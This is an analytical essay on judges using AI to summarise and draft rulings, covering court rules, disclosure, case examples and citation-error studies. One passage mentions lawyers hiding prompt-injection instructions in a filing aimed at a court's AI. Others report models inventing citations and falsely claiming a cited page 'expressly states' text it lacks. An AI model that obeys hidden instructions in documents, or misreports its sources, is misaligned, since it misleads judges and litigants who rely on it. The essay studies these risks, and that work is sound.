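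Pasquale cites *Tickner v Chapman*, a 1995 Australian case, as legal support. A government minister had to consider representations about whether a proposed development would harm land that First Nations women regarded as sacred, but he relied on a summary. Justice Burchett held that a minister may have help in finding out what the documents say but must evaluate them himself. Justice Kiefel held that "a mere summary" was not enough, because the minister would then be considering someone else's view of the material. The case concerns a single statute about ministers, but Kiefel based her reading of "consider" on what judges do, so her standard should suit judges at least as well.

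However, *Tickner* is about reading and gives little guidance on who must write. A judge might satisfy Kiefel's test if she studied both sides' papers, reached a decision and had a model write it up, but she would fail it if she read only an AI summary, even if she then wrote every word herself. Courts usually treat summarising as safer than drafting, but on this reasoning it is riskier.

Pasquale does not expect decision-makers to read everything. In another Australian case, where the submissions ran to more than 700 pages, he would require personal attention only to the core arguments and the points that could decide the matter. If there are too many cases even for that, he says, the government needs more decision-makers. That is a reasonable demand to make of a legislature, but it is little help to a trial judge who has a full docket and no clerk and can't appoint more judges.

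### Clerks, again

Pasquale gives two reasons why judges' practice of signing text written by law clerks doesn't justify signing text written by a model. He argues first that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has experienced, while a model only predicts the next token and can't grasp what losing would mean to the person affected. He also argues that the comparison is irrelevant, because the duty to consider the case belongs to the official and even an excellent assistant can't perform it.

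The first answer is weaker because how a system produces text is poor evidence of the quality of its reasons. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-5 followed the choice-of-law rules more faithfully than the federal judges did. An earlier article by Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) relied more on this kind of objection. They argued that models can't reliably identify the grounds for a decision because predicting words differs from understanding a text, and that leading chatbots were opaque and possibly biased. Some of those objections would not apply to better models.

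The second answer would hold however much models improved, but it also counts against a judge who signs a clerk's draft without thinking about it. Pasquale seems willing to accept this, since he says a minister may not rubber-stamp a document, whether assistants or a model wrote it. Anyone who adopts his argument against AI drafting should be prepared to apply it to much of the existing practice in chambers.

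A duty to defend the reasoning in a ruling would be easier to justify than a duty to come up with it. Cofone writes in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that courts using AI must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions. Judges often adopt arguments from lawyers' briefs, and people don't think less of a ruling because the winning argument came from a lawyer. Under this duty, a judge could also adopt an argument from a model, provided she had tested it, believed it and could answer objections to it.

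Hardly anyone asks a judge to answer objections after she has signed a ruling, but lawyers face such questions all the time. Daily Journal's *Vibe lawyering* describes a lawyer who files a brief with perfect citations that he never thought through, then can't reconstruct the argument when the judge questions him in court. Because a judge has no such hearing to prepare for, she has to find any flaws in her reasoning before the ruling goes out, and many judges say they do this by writing.

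### Whether writing is part of deciding

John Kralik, who spent sixteen years as a judge in Los Angeles, takes this position in *The thinking judge cannot be automated* (Kralik, 2026). He argues that judges may use AI as a tool but must personally read the key pleadings and evidence, assess the law and the witnesses' credibility, and write the essential parts of their decisions. A judge who does this can still discover that an opinion "won't write", meaning that the reasoning doesn't support the intended result.

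Judges have long had clerks draft their rulings, which is evidence against the strong form of this claim, that judges must write in order to decide. If it were true, a large share of US federal rulings would be defective, but neither appeal courts nor losing parties treat them that way. Judges also rule from the bench without writing anything.

But the use of clerks doesn't entirely refute the claim, because a clerk may discover while drafting that a ruling is hard to justify. If a judge tells a clerk to deny a motion and the clerk finds that the leading case supports granting it, the clerk will usually tell the judge, who then benefits from the writing without having done it. A model given the same instruction will usually just write the denial. A court that replaces a clerk with a model may therefore lose a warning that nobody had thought of as one of the clerk's duties.

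A judge can get back part of that warning by also asking the model for the opposite ruling, or for the points on which her preferred result is most open to attack. If the two drafts are equally convincing, she at least learns that the first draft's polish was not evidence that it was right. She still has to choose between them, and comparing them takes time.

So Kralik's limit to the "essential parts" seems about right. A judge gains little from composing a procedural history, but more from explaining in writing why she believed one witness over another or why a precedent that looks similar doesn't apply. Data on how often writing such an explanation changes a judge's mind would help, since the case for it relies mostly on what judges remember about their own work.

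Another, longer-term worry applies even when the model gives good advice. Thomas Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that repeatedly deferring to a better adviser erodes people's ability to judge, even though each decision to defer may be sensible. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), he is particularly concerned about institutions that require a justification only from people who depart from a recommendation. Nevada's procedure is close to this, and its referees may become worse at spotting recommendations they should reject after signing many others.

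### Who is harmed, and what checking repairs

Unchecked text can harm the person in the case, the law that later courts apply, and the court itself. Verification works much better against some of these harms than others.

For the litigant, the harm is a wrong result or an argument that nobody heard. Comparing the draft with the case file would have caught the remarks that Neals's first opinion wrongly attributed to CorMedix. That comparison is less useful for finding an argument the draft leaves out. To find one, someone has to start from the parties' briefs instead of the draft, list each side's main points and look for the court's answer to each. Even if the opinion answers every point, the model may have supplied an answer that the judge never weighed. The litigant may then not have been heard, and comparing documents will not reveal this.

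The harm to later law comes from false or misdescribed precedents that other people cite. A trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but lawyers still find it in databases and quote it, and copies remain even if the court withdraws it. Verification is most effective against this harm because the sources are public. In *The art of judging in the era of AI*, Karin Schwartz (2026), a settlement judge in California, expects the errors to become subtler as the tools improve, such as missed distinctions and mischaracterised holdings. Finding these errors takes a careful reader, who can then correct them.

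Schwartz is mainly concerned about what she calls "discretion flattening", which can happen even when the AI is not wrong. Judges routinely decide questions that have no single legal answer, such as whether a delay was reasonable or whether a party had good cause. If hundreds of judges start from the same model's suggestion, their answers may become more alike. Coan and Surden (2025) point to a related problem, that a model's confident, apparently neutral legal analysis can contain value choices that users don't notice.

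Less variation between judges would sometimes be welcome, for example in bail decisions. But a legislature that wants uniform results can write a rule. When it leaves a question to judges' discretion and they all accept the same product's default answer, the results are uniform even though no one in authority chose them. Appeal courts would also have fewer competing solutions from trial judges to compare. Checking citations would not prevent these problems, because every citation may be correct.

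The harm to the institution is that people can no longer tell whether anyone decided the case. A judge's signature settles who is responsible, but the lawyer Jon Polenberg, whose article is discussed in Legal Theory Blog's *Polenberg on Artificial Intelligence and Legal Attribution* (2026), argues that it leaves open a prior question: "Whose judgment is the output?" A judge can accept full responsibility for a decision she did not make, much as a minister resigns over a subordinate's mistake.

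Verification is necessary to prevent this harm but far from sufficient. A ruling can pass every check and still contain a choice that no person made, and the parties can't see the checking. When Wingate withheld an explanation in Mississippi, appeal judges suspected AI even in his legal analysis, which he may have written himself. Daily Journal's *Beyond chatbots* argues that a public left without an explanation will imagine one, possibly worse than the truth. It also concedes that courts have never been fully open about how judges work with clerks. To repair the institutional harm, a judge has to make the decision herself and leave some record that shows others she did.

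### The case for open, limited use

In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat reports that Pasquale and the former federal judge Katherine Forrest were both optimistic about using AI to work through large amounts of information in complex cases and as a sounding board for judges. People on both sides of this debate accept some AI assistance but disagree about where it should stop.

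Arbel and Hoffman would allow AI to go further because they have less faith in what judges do unaided. When a contract doesn't cover what happened, the court has to supply the missing term, and legal scholars have long suspected that judges then write in their own policy preferences. The models' success at predicting hidden terms suggests that contracts contain more evidence of what the parties wanted than judges had managed to extract. Arbel and Hoffman therefore recommend models partly to help judges and lawyers correct "their own overconfidence" and see a range of possible outcomes.

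The experiments on fluent text showed people trusting a model too much, but here the judge trusts herself too much and the model gives her a reason to reread the contract. The same person can do either, probably depending on whether she asks the model open questions or, like the judge in Cartagena, leading ones.

Under Arbel and Hoffman's conditions, a model's prediction would be treated as evidence that the other side can contest. Whoever offers it must disclose the model, its version, the prompt, the settings and whether it had access to the web. The opponent has the same contract and can run a competing query. A judge who privately consults a model about the parties' intentions has in effect ordered an expert report that neither side can cross-examine, so she should tell the parties beforehand or appoint a neutral expert. Asking several models adds little protection because they tend to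 make the same mistakes.

The article also proposes that companies name a model in their contracts, just as they already choose which state's law will apply. The model's answer would then rest on the parties' consent, which Pasquale's argument doesn't consider. Companies that agreed to use a model would have little ground for complaint, but a defendant like Payalef hasn't agreed to one, and neither have most people who claim benefits or face eviction.

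Arbel and Hoffman say that drafting rulings with AI is "decidedly not what we recommend" and that their evidence wouldn't support it. It would therefore be wrong to cite their results as an argument for letting software write a court's reasons.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) doubt even the limited version. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, they conclude that language models are not yet fit for use in judicial chambers. Arbel and Hoffman designed their hidden-term test partly to answer them. The test is a good but limited reply, because courts mainly need help with terms the parties never wrote. Arbel and Hoffman think the result probably carries over to those terms, but there is still nothing to check the model's answers against.

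A third position is that both camps are too confident about what a good decision is. Defenders of machines often say that people have a right to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Cox (2026) gives reasons to doubt both this and the claim that humans deserve preference because they can explain themselves. In Frazier and Cox's summary, the first claim depends on knowing what "better" means, and the second is weakened because judges, too, are often unsure what they ought to do and struggle to explain their choices.

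Cox's point limits the first step of Pasquale's argument. If a judge must choose between two defensible results, an honest account of her reasons will not fully explain why she chose one over the other. The losing party can still have the case decided by a person who considered both results and can be criticised for the choice.

### What the public accepts

The discussion so far concerns whether a court's authority is justified. Researchers have studied the separate question of whether people accept that authority by describing hypothetical cases to members of the public.

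*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments comparing human judges with AI ones. People rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI proceeding included a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret, and in some comparisons it disappeared. The effect of the hearing fits decades of work by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others, who found that people are more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they feel the authority listened to them.

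People's preference for a human was related mainly to how accurate and thorough they expected the decision to be, and less to distinctively human qualities. So the public shared Pasquale's conclusion, at least on average, but not much of his reasoning. If people come to think that models are more accurate than judges, their preference may fade, but that wouldn't make his argument any stronger or weaker.

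These experiments put the AI in the judge's place, whereas in New Jersey, Mississippi, Esquel and Cartagena a judge signed a ruling that software had helped to write. Someone who accepts a human judge using a research tool might accept or reject a robot judge, so people's views of one don't establish their views of the other.

A 2023 survey by Dovilė Barysė and Roee Sarel comes closer to assisted judging. They asked how fair it is to use algorithms at four stages of a case: gathering information, analysing it, choosing the decision and carrying it out. Respondents generally considered algorithms fairer for gathering information than at the later stages. The survey was exploratory and covered algorithms in general, not chatbots. Drafting also fits badly into the four stages, because a judge may have a model write the reasons after she has chosen the result, yet the text is full of analysis.

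The simplest way to study how disclosure affects trust is to tell half the participants that the judge used AI and tell the other half nothing. Lower trust in the first group might suggest that a court is better off not disclosing, but only if its use of AI stays secret, which it didn't for Richeri, Neals or Wingate. A more useful study would include a third group who learn about the AI by accident after the court has said nothing. It would also need to specify what the judge used AI for, since "used AI" could mean anything from correcting commas to picking the winner, and participants will otherwise guess.

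People in the Schneiders experiment were no warier of advice labelled as a model's work, but they had nothing at stake in it. A court most needs the people it rules against to accept it, and someone who has just lost custody of a child may react very differently to the same label.

Even a perfect survey could not settle whether judges must do their own reasoning. Respondents rate a short description and never see the case file, so they might approve of a court whose judges sign drafts without reading them. If trust falls after a court discloses that it uses AI, that is not always a loss, because some of that trust may have rested on a false belief about who was doing the work.

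Surveys could test Pasquale's prediction that fully automated administration would alienate people. But his central claim is about what an official owes to the particular person who loses, and other people's approval doesn't remove that person's right to it.

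## Rules for judges who use AI: bans, permission with checking, and disclosure

Courts have had to write rules on AI before it was settled whether judges must do their own reasoning. The rules follow three main models. The High Court of Kerala, a state in southern India, bans AI from decisions and legal reasoning. The US federal courts, the courts of England and Wales, and Brazil's National Council of Justice let judges use it if they check the results. The European Union treats software made for judges as a high-risk product and puts many of the duties on its suppliers. UNESCO has also issued voluntary guidelines for courts.

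| Rules | Who must check what | Telling the parties | Stated consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala (2025) | Judges and staff check whatever an approved tool produces | The court keeps an internal record | Disciplinary action |
| US federal courts (2025) | Every user checks all AI output | Users should consider it | None |
| England and Wales (2025) | The judge checks anything issued in his or her name | No general duty | None |
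| Brazil (2025) | The judge reviews any AI-assisted draft | Optional, but the court's system must log the use | The judge stays fully responsible |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Trained people oversee the system | Required for people the decision affects | Fines, mainly for suppliers |
| UNESCO (2025) | Judges verify the output | Recommended | None |

A losing party mostly wants to know whether the ruling stands. That depends on the ordinary law of appeals, not on the penalties in the last column, as it did for Payalef in Chubut, where the AI directives didn't cover invalid rulings.

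### Kerala's ban

Kerala's July 2025 policy governs the trial courts below the High Court. Judges there may not use AI "to arrive at any findings, reliefs, order or judgment under any circumstances", according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. They also may not let it replace their legal reasoning. Onmanorama's *Kerala HC bars district judiciary from using AI in decision-making, legal reasoning* (2025) reports that the policy covers judicial work on any device and limits staff to approved tools. Staff must verify what those tools produce, including translations.

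Courts must also record which tools they used and how a person verified the output, as Telangana Today's *AI tools not for decision making* (2025) reports. According to Universidad de los Andes' database entry on the rules, *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*, they are binding, training is mandatory, and violations can lead to discipline.

Overtrust is the best argument for a ban, because a ban doesn't depend on judges' ability to catch a model's errors. A ban would also satisfy Pasquale, because a judge who obeyed it would have to work through the case.

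The ban is hard to enforce, as Neals's ban was in his own chambers. Kerala's internal record does little to help, since someone who breaks the ban is unlikely to write it down. The restriction to approved tools is easier to enforce, because a court can block other sites on its own computers, though not on a clerk's phone.

The ban also leaves unclear whether judges may use AI for some kinds of drafting. A judge who has decided a case and then asks a model to write the reasons has arguably not used it to arrive at a judgment, but she has used it for the legal reasoning. It is less clear whether she may ask it to shorten reasons she wrote herself.

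Gujarat's High Court later became the second in India to adopt an AI policy, according to TaxGuru, an Indian legal and tax site. The policy makes judges personally responsible for their use of AI and requires assistants to tell the judge when they have used it, whereas Neals's intern told nobody. Under such a rule, an assistant who thinks of ChatGPT as ordinary research would know to mention it, though someone willing to ignore a ban might ignore this duty too.

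### Permission with checking

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance to its judges and staff on 31 July 2025, eight days after Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings. It never published the text, but the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described it in a letter to Senator Grassley. The guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions. It also recommends that users independently verify everything a model produces, and reminds them that they and anyone who approved the use are accountable for the result.

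The guidance recommends only that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom, so a judge can comply by considering the question briefly and telling no one.

No new guidance had replaced this by September 2026. Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the judiciary's AI task force, said then that further recommendations could come within the next year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in San Antonio, Texas, explained in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy. New York's state courts have gone further with an interim policy that binds every judge and employee, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*.

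In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025) defends letting individual judges decide whether to use AI. He argues that the law already trusts judges with life-or-death decisions, so it is odd to assume they can't use a research tool sensibly. He adds that judges who accept AI output uncritically risk their reputations and more reversals on appeal. His position has some support from the principle of judicial independence, because an administrator who could punish judges for how they prepare rulings would have a new way to pressure them. But the risks Rodriguez describes fall partly on litigants, who have no say in whether the judge uses AI.

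In England and Wales, the judiciary's guidance, last updated in October 2025, makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name. It advises against using AI for legal research or analysis but accepts it for summarising. Judges do not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, whether a person or a program did it.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* followed on 9 October 2026. It promises that AI will support judges' decisions without replacing them. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, attributes the statement to the incoming Master of the Rolls, the country's senior civil judge. The statement is meant for the senior judges and officials who plan training, pilots and purchases, so trial judges still need the 2025 guidance to know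 what to check.

Brazil's Resolution 615, which the National Council of Justice adopted in March 2025, allows judges and staff to use commercial chatbots as an aid, but the judge must guide, verify and review the work and remains fully responsible for the decision. Judges and staff may not enter confidential case material unless they have anonymised it. The resolution treats drafting help as low-risk if the judge gives the instructions and controls the final version. It treats tools that weigh evidence or apply the law to particular facts as high-risk, and courts must audit and monitor them.

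A Brazilian judge who drafts with generative AI may choose whether to mention it in the ruling, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The judge can thus avoid a distracting label, and an inspector can still find out later that she used a model. But the system can't log what someone does in a private ChatGPT account, and a record that a judge used AI is much less informative than the prompts. Few judges are likely to disclose their use voluntarily, given the low rate that Motta reports.

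UNESCO's guidelines for courts, published in December 2025, set out 15 principles, including human oversight, transparency and auditability. They recommend that judges verify AI output and be open about using it. They are not binding, so they are most useful as a starting point for a court that has no rules on AI.

### The EU's product rules

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Suppliers must test and document such a system and design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The act specifically requires the design to help them stay aware of automation bias.

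A court that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the system helps to make decisions about people, the court must tell them. A person significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Litigants have weaker disclosure rights under the American, English and Brazilian rules.

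The oversight duty makes checking possible but doesn't require a judge to open each cited case. Even if a product links every claim to its source and warns about automation bias, a busy judge could still sign the draft unread.

The act's high-risk class excludes purely administrative work, such as anonymising judgments. A supplier can also keep a product out of the class by documenting that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only improves work a person has finished or prepares for an assessment a person will make. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A tool that polishes a judge's completed ruling would probably qualify. A summarising tool is a harder case, because its work may look preparatory but still influence the outcome.

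The biggest gap concerns general-purpose chatbots. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the use its supplier intends, and neither Perplexity, which Wingate's clerk used, nor ChatGPT, which Neals's intern used, was made specifically for judges. It is not clear that these duties would have applied if the same things had happened in Europe with the duties in force. The act does treat anyone who converts a general system to a high-risk purpose as its supplier, with a supplier's duties. That rule could cover a court that builds a drafting tool on a chatbot, but it is hard to apply to a clerk typing a question.

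Suppliers who breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, and regulators may not interfere with judges' work on cases. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, so litigants in the EU can't rely on them until then.

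### An open use: VP Evans v HMRC

A judge's disclosure of AI use can be both short and useful. In August 2025 Christopher McNall, a British tax judge in the First-tier Tribunal, ruled on a request for documents in eleven tax appeals worth about £15 million. The taxpayers wanted HMRC, the UK tax authority, to hand over old tax returns and correspondence about offshore trusts. In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC*, McNall (2025) granted part of the request and added eight short paragraphs about his use of AI.

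The judge used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which judges can access through a secure platform, mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate, writing, "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this material." He did not use AI for legal research. He thought the tool suited this case because the parties' arguments were all in writing and he did not have to decide whether any witness was honest.

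The statement was useful to the parties because the tool had mainly summarised documents that both sides already had. They could compare the decision with their own submissions and see whether McNall had missed or distorted an argument. This comparison would have been much harder if he had used a model to weigh testimony.

The rest of the decision also shows signs of a judge thinking. McNall doubted that HMRC had searched its files properly, partly because the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were not on its list. He ordered another search and told HMRC to disclose documents that hurt its case, which the tribunal does not usually require. He refused to order the release of internal HMRC papers because the taxpayers could only speculate about what the papers would prove. A model could have produced this compromise too, so his statement that the judgment was "entirely mine" matters.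 The statement is specific and public, and he would be in serious trouble if it were false.

The word "principally" in his disclosure leaves open whether he used Copilot for anything besides summaries, and he did not attach his prompts. He also did not say outright that he read the papers in full as well as the summaries, but he listed the five sets of submissions he had considered, which suggests that he did.

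Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* described McNall's decision as apparently the first of its kind published in the UK. A judge who discloses a limited use of AI can't control how others summarize it, and this headline suggests a broader use than McNall described, although he did call the summaries a first draft.

### The footnote about Judge Rodriguez

Rodriguez received a harsher response after he talked openly about AI. In 2024, after a long trial over a Texas election law, he struck down a provision that made it a crime to accept payment for "vote harvesting". The term covers certain efforts to win votes in person while a voter has a mail ballot at hand. The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on 12 February 2026.

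In *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, Jones (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit panel that "Shoddy hypothetical analysis is not what our federalist system requires". In a footnote to that sentence, Jones said District Judge Rodriguez had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI as an adjunct to his work on a Texas election case, but added, "Whether it was this case is uncertain." Jones also warned there that the public must not "perceive that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools". The other two judges joined the opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reprinted the footnote the same day.

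The panel held that Rodriguez should not have struck down the whole provision before Texas had enforced it, and that his injunction violated state officials' immunity. AI was not a ground for the reversal. The Fifth Circuit had disagreed with him repeatedly in this lawsuit. In a later appeal, *La Union v. Abbott* (2026), the court remarked in August 2026 that it had reversed the district court "on everything".

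The panel could have resolved its uncertainty by reading the account Rodriguez had already published of the experiment, which used the same case and provision. He had asked a document-review product called Merlin to draft findings about the provision only after issuing his own ruling, and he kept that ruling out of the system so that it would not bias the test. Zeller (2026), in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*, quotes a passage from the Journal that gives the same sequence. Zeller, a lawyer for an AI security company, concludes that the article did not support the footnote's insinuation.

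He is right about the drafting, but the footnote had some basis. Rodriguez's chambers used Merlin to find exhibits and testimony in the lawsuit, and he used one of its AI summaries as a starting point for locating evidence. He does not specify which of the lawsuit's several rulings this helped with. "Adjunct" is a fair word for this help, but it was unfair to attach the remark to a sentence about shoddy analysis, because that invited readers to blame the software.

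The experiment also shows why it matters that a judge rules before prompting the AI. Only two or three of the 12 pages in Merlin's first draft were relevant, and the draft discussed parties who had left the case. Rodriguez got better results with a more detailed prompt, in which he asked for conclusions "showing how" the provision had limited the plaintiffs' speech. This wording did no harm because he had already ruled for the plaintiffs. If he had used it before ruling, he would have been asking for one side's case. Dated prompts in the court's records would have let the appeal judges check which came first instead of guessing.

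The footnote does not seem to have discouraged Rodriguez. In his 2025 article he wrote that he would not currently use AI to draft orders, but in April 2026 he was one of three judges who told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that they use it to help draft rulings but do not rely on it to decide cases. A state judge facing re-election might have reacted differently, since federal judges have life tenure.

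### Should judges have to disclose?

Disclosure helps the people most likely to find mistakes. In Mississippi and New Jersey, the losing side's lawyers found the errors without knowing that a chatbot had helped write the rulings. With a short notice, lawyers would know where to look first, and someone without a lawyer would have a reason to look up a quotation. A judge who has to write such a notice also has to ask the staff what they did, a question several judges in the Jaitley survey could not have answered.

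Opponents of disclosure reply that judges don't list their clerks' contributions or their database searches, and that readers should judge the reasons as written. This is convincing for a legal argument, which a lawyer can test without knowing who wrote it. It is less convincing for a summary of testimony, because readers who weren't at the hearing can't tell what it leaves out.

In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended that people declare any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). If English courts adopt this, judges would still have no general duty to declare their own use. The difference can be defended, since a witness statement is supposed to record what a person remembers, and a model's wording could change that. But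 the same danger arises when a judge uses a model to summarise the witness's evidence, and the witness has the same interest in knowing.

Disclosure may also encourage appeals. A losing party has an incentive to treat a judge's disclosed use of AI as a defect, and even a hopeless challenge takes time and money. The risk is greater under a test like the Esquel chamber's than under the tests of Colombia's Constitutional Court or Chubut's high court. A disclosure duty would therefore work best alongside a rule that AI use alone is not a ground of appeal.

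Suspicion is harder to prevent. In Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026), Amy Cyphert, a law professor at West Virginia University, said that AI could undermine confidence in the judiciary when it is "already at a historic low". Voluntary disclosure brings suspicion on the judges who disclose, as the footnote did on Rodriguez, while colleagues who say nothing avoid it. If every judge had to disclose AI use, a notice would no longer single anyone out.

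But requiring judges to declare any use of AI could make the notice meaningless. Legal databases now have AI built in, so almost every ruling would carry the same sentence. The notice has to identify the task, for example "A model summarised the parties' submissions, and I checked the summary against them", because "AI assisted in preparing this decision" doesn't help a reader. Colombia's criteria, by contrast, demand too much explanation.

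If a judge discloses which AI product they use, parties may tailor their filings to it. They could also attempt prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document for an AI system to follow. Zeller's company, JetStream Security, reported in July 2026 that a Brazilian court had sanctioned lawyers for doing this in a filing. A judge could reduce the risk by describing in the ruling what the AI was used for and naming the product only in the court's internal record.

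A workable rule would combine Brazil's automatic record with a notice like McNall's. The judge would disclose when a model had drafted part of the reasons or summarised evidence or arguments, but not when it had corrected spelling or found a case that the judge then read. Neither the notice nor the record would cover AI use that the judge doesn't know about and the court's system can't detect, so the rule would also need Gujarat's requirement that assistants tell the judge when they use AI.

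## What it takes to check one AI-drafted order

Most rules that allow judges to draft with AI require them to check the result but do not specify how much checking is enough. For a single order, the amount needed depends on how often AI drafts are wrong, how many of the errors a checker would find, and how much time the draft saved. Researchers have measured error rates and detection rates for citations. No published study appears to have measured how much time judges save, so any figure for it is an assumption.

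### How often current tools are wrong

The most quoted error rates are out of date because they come from tests of models of the GPT-4 generation or older. Williams cites two of these studies. Matthew Dahl and colleagues found in 2024 that general-purpose models got 58% to 82% of case-law questions wrong, and Varun Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries.

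Fabrications have become rarer since then, but not steadily. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, then looked up more than 8,000 citations. Around 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models matched no case or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so a checker has more to look up. These rates don't include real cases cited for points they don't support.

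Tools that search a legal source before answering make fewer errors per sentence, but a judge signs the whole document. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight such systems on 317 questions about EU data protection law and Luxembourg's civil law, and split each answer into separate factual claims. In the best system, which combined a keyword search with GPT-5, only 1.5% of the claims about data protection were unsupported or wrong. But its answers averaged 18 claims each, so 20% of the answers still contained at least one such claim. In the worst systems, nearly half the answers did.

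The risk is higher when the model hasn't been given the right authority. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) had models read a passage from a US ruling and pick which of five descriptions fit the case cited there. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct description with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". Six generative models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, still chose a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly cheap models running with little or no reasoning, so leading models may do better. Still, if a search misses the controlling case, chambers should expect the draft to cite a similar case instead of noting that the right one is missing.

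References to cases usually need more checking than references to statutes. In models' answers to the Japanese bar exam, 66.9% of references to precedents were wrong, compared with 14.8% of references to statutes, according to *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026). The Indian tests in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* suggest that recently amended statutes are an exception.

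People also make mistakes in legal research. In 2025 the testing company Vals AI gave 200 research questions to four AI tools and a group of practising lawyers. The tools scored higher, though the lawyers did better on issues that needed deeper nuance (Scott, *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*, 2025). Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part (LawNext, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). A chambers that stops drafting with AI therefore still has to check its citations.

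### What checking software catches

Software can do part of the checking. To find out how much, Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 short legal texts containing 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 were faulty. They took 1,000 of the texts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half of them, using the five kinds described earlier. The other 300 were model-generated statements about what a case had decided, which the researchers checked by hand, finding only 42 correct.

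They then tested five models on 390 of the texts, with and without tools for searching the web and CourtListener, a free database of US rulings. GPT-5 with the tools found the most errors, 84.4%, up from 58.2% without them. But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong, so a clerk would have had to check about three false alarms for every two real errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, was right in 76.1% of its flags but found only 62.8% of the errors.

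| Type of error | Number in the full set | Found by GPT-5 with tools | Found by Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 158 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong case name | 189 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong page | 177 | 52.8% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotation | 167 | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Misstated holding | 416 | 83.2% | 60.3% |

Gemini and GPT-5 both found every nonexistent case, but they also flagged real ones. Of the 132 correct citations in the test texts that CourtListener could not match, Gemini flagged 65.9% as fabricated and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. When a case is "not found", a clerk should therefore search elsewhere before concluding that it is fake.

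A report that flags no errors can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues examined a sample of the errors GPT-5 missed and found that in 36.7% of cases it had reached its limit of 30 steps before verifying the citation. In others it had stopped early without checking everything. The texts had a median of two citations each, so a full order would be much harder for such a system to check completely. Checking software should list the citations it did not check, because otherwise a clerk will assume they are correct.

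Models are weakest at judging whether a real case supports the point it is cited for. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) corrupted genuine citations from court opinions and briefs. When Verma substituted an unrelated case, the 14 model set-ups detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When Verma changed only the page number, so that the cited page was about the same dispute but did not support the sentence, they detected the error 37% to 61% of the time in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

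The models tended to accept a page because it was on the same topic. One test sentence quoted a 1993 ruling about Donald Trump's casinos for the principle that courts must read statements in context. The page Verma supplied was instead about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted it and invented a sentence that the page supposedly contained. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed, GPT-5 similarly claimed that the page "expressly states" words that were not there. A clerk who relies on the model's explanation instead of opening the page would therefore be checking the draft against invented text.

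An ordinary text search can find many of these errors without a language model. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted a citation with a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time. A text search would also catch the altered quotations in Liu's test, where the researchers had replaced a word or two with synonyms. It would raise some false alarms over brackets, ellipses and badly scanned pages, but a clerk can resolve those quickly.

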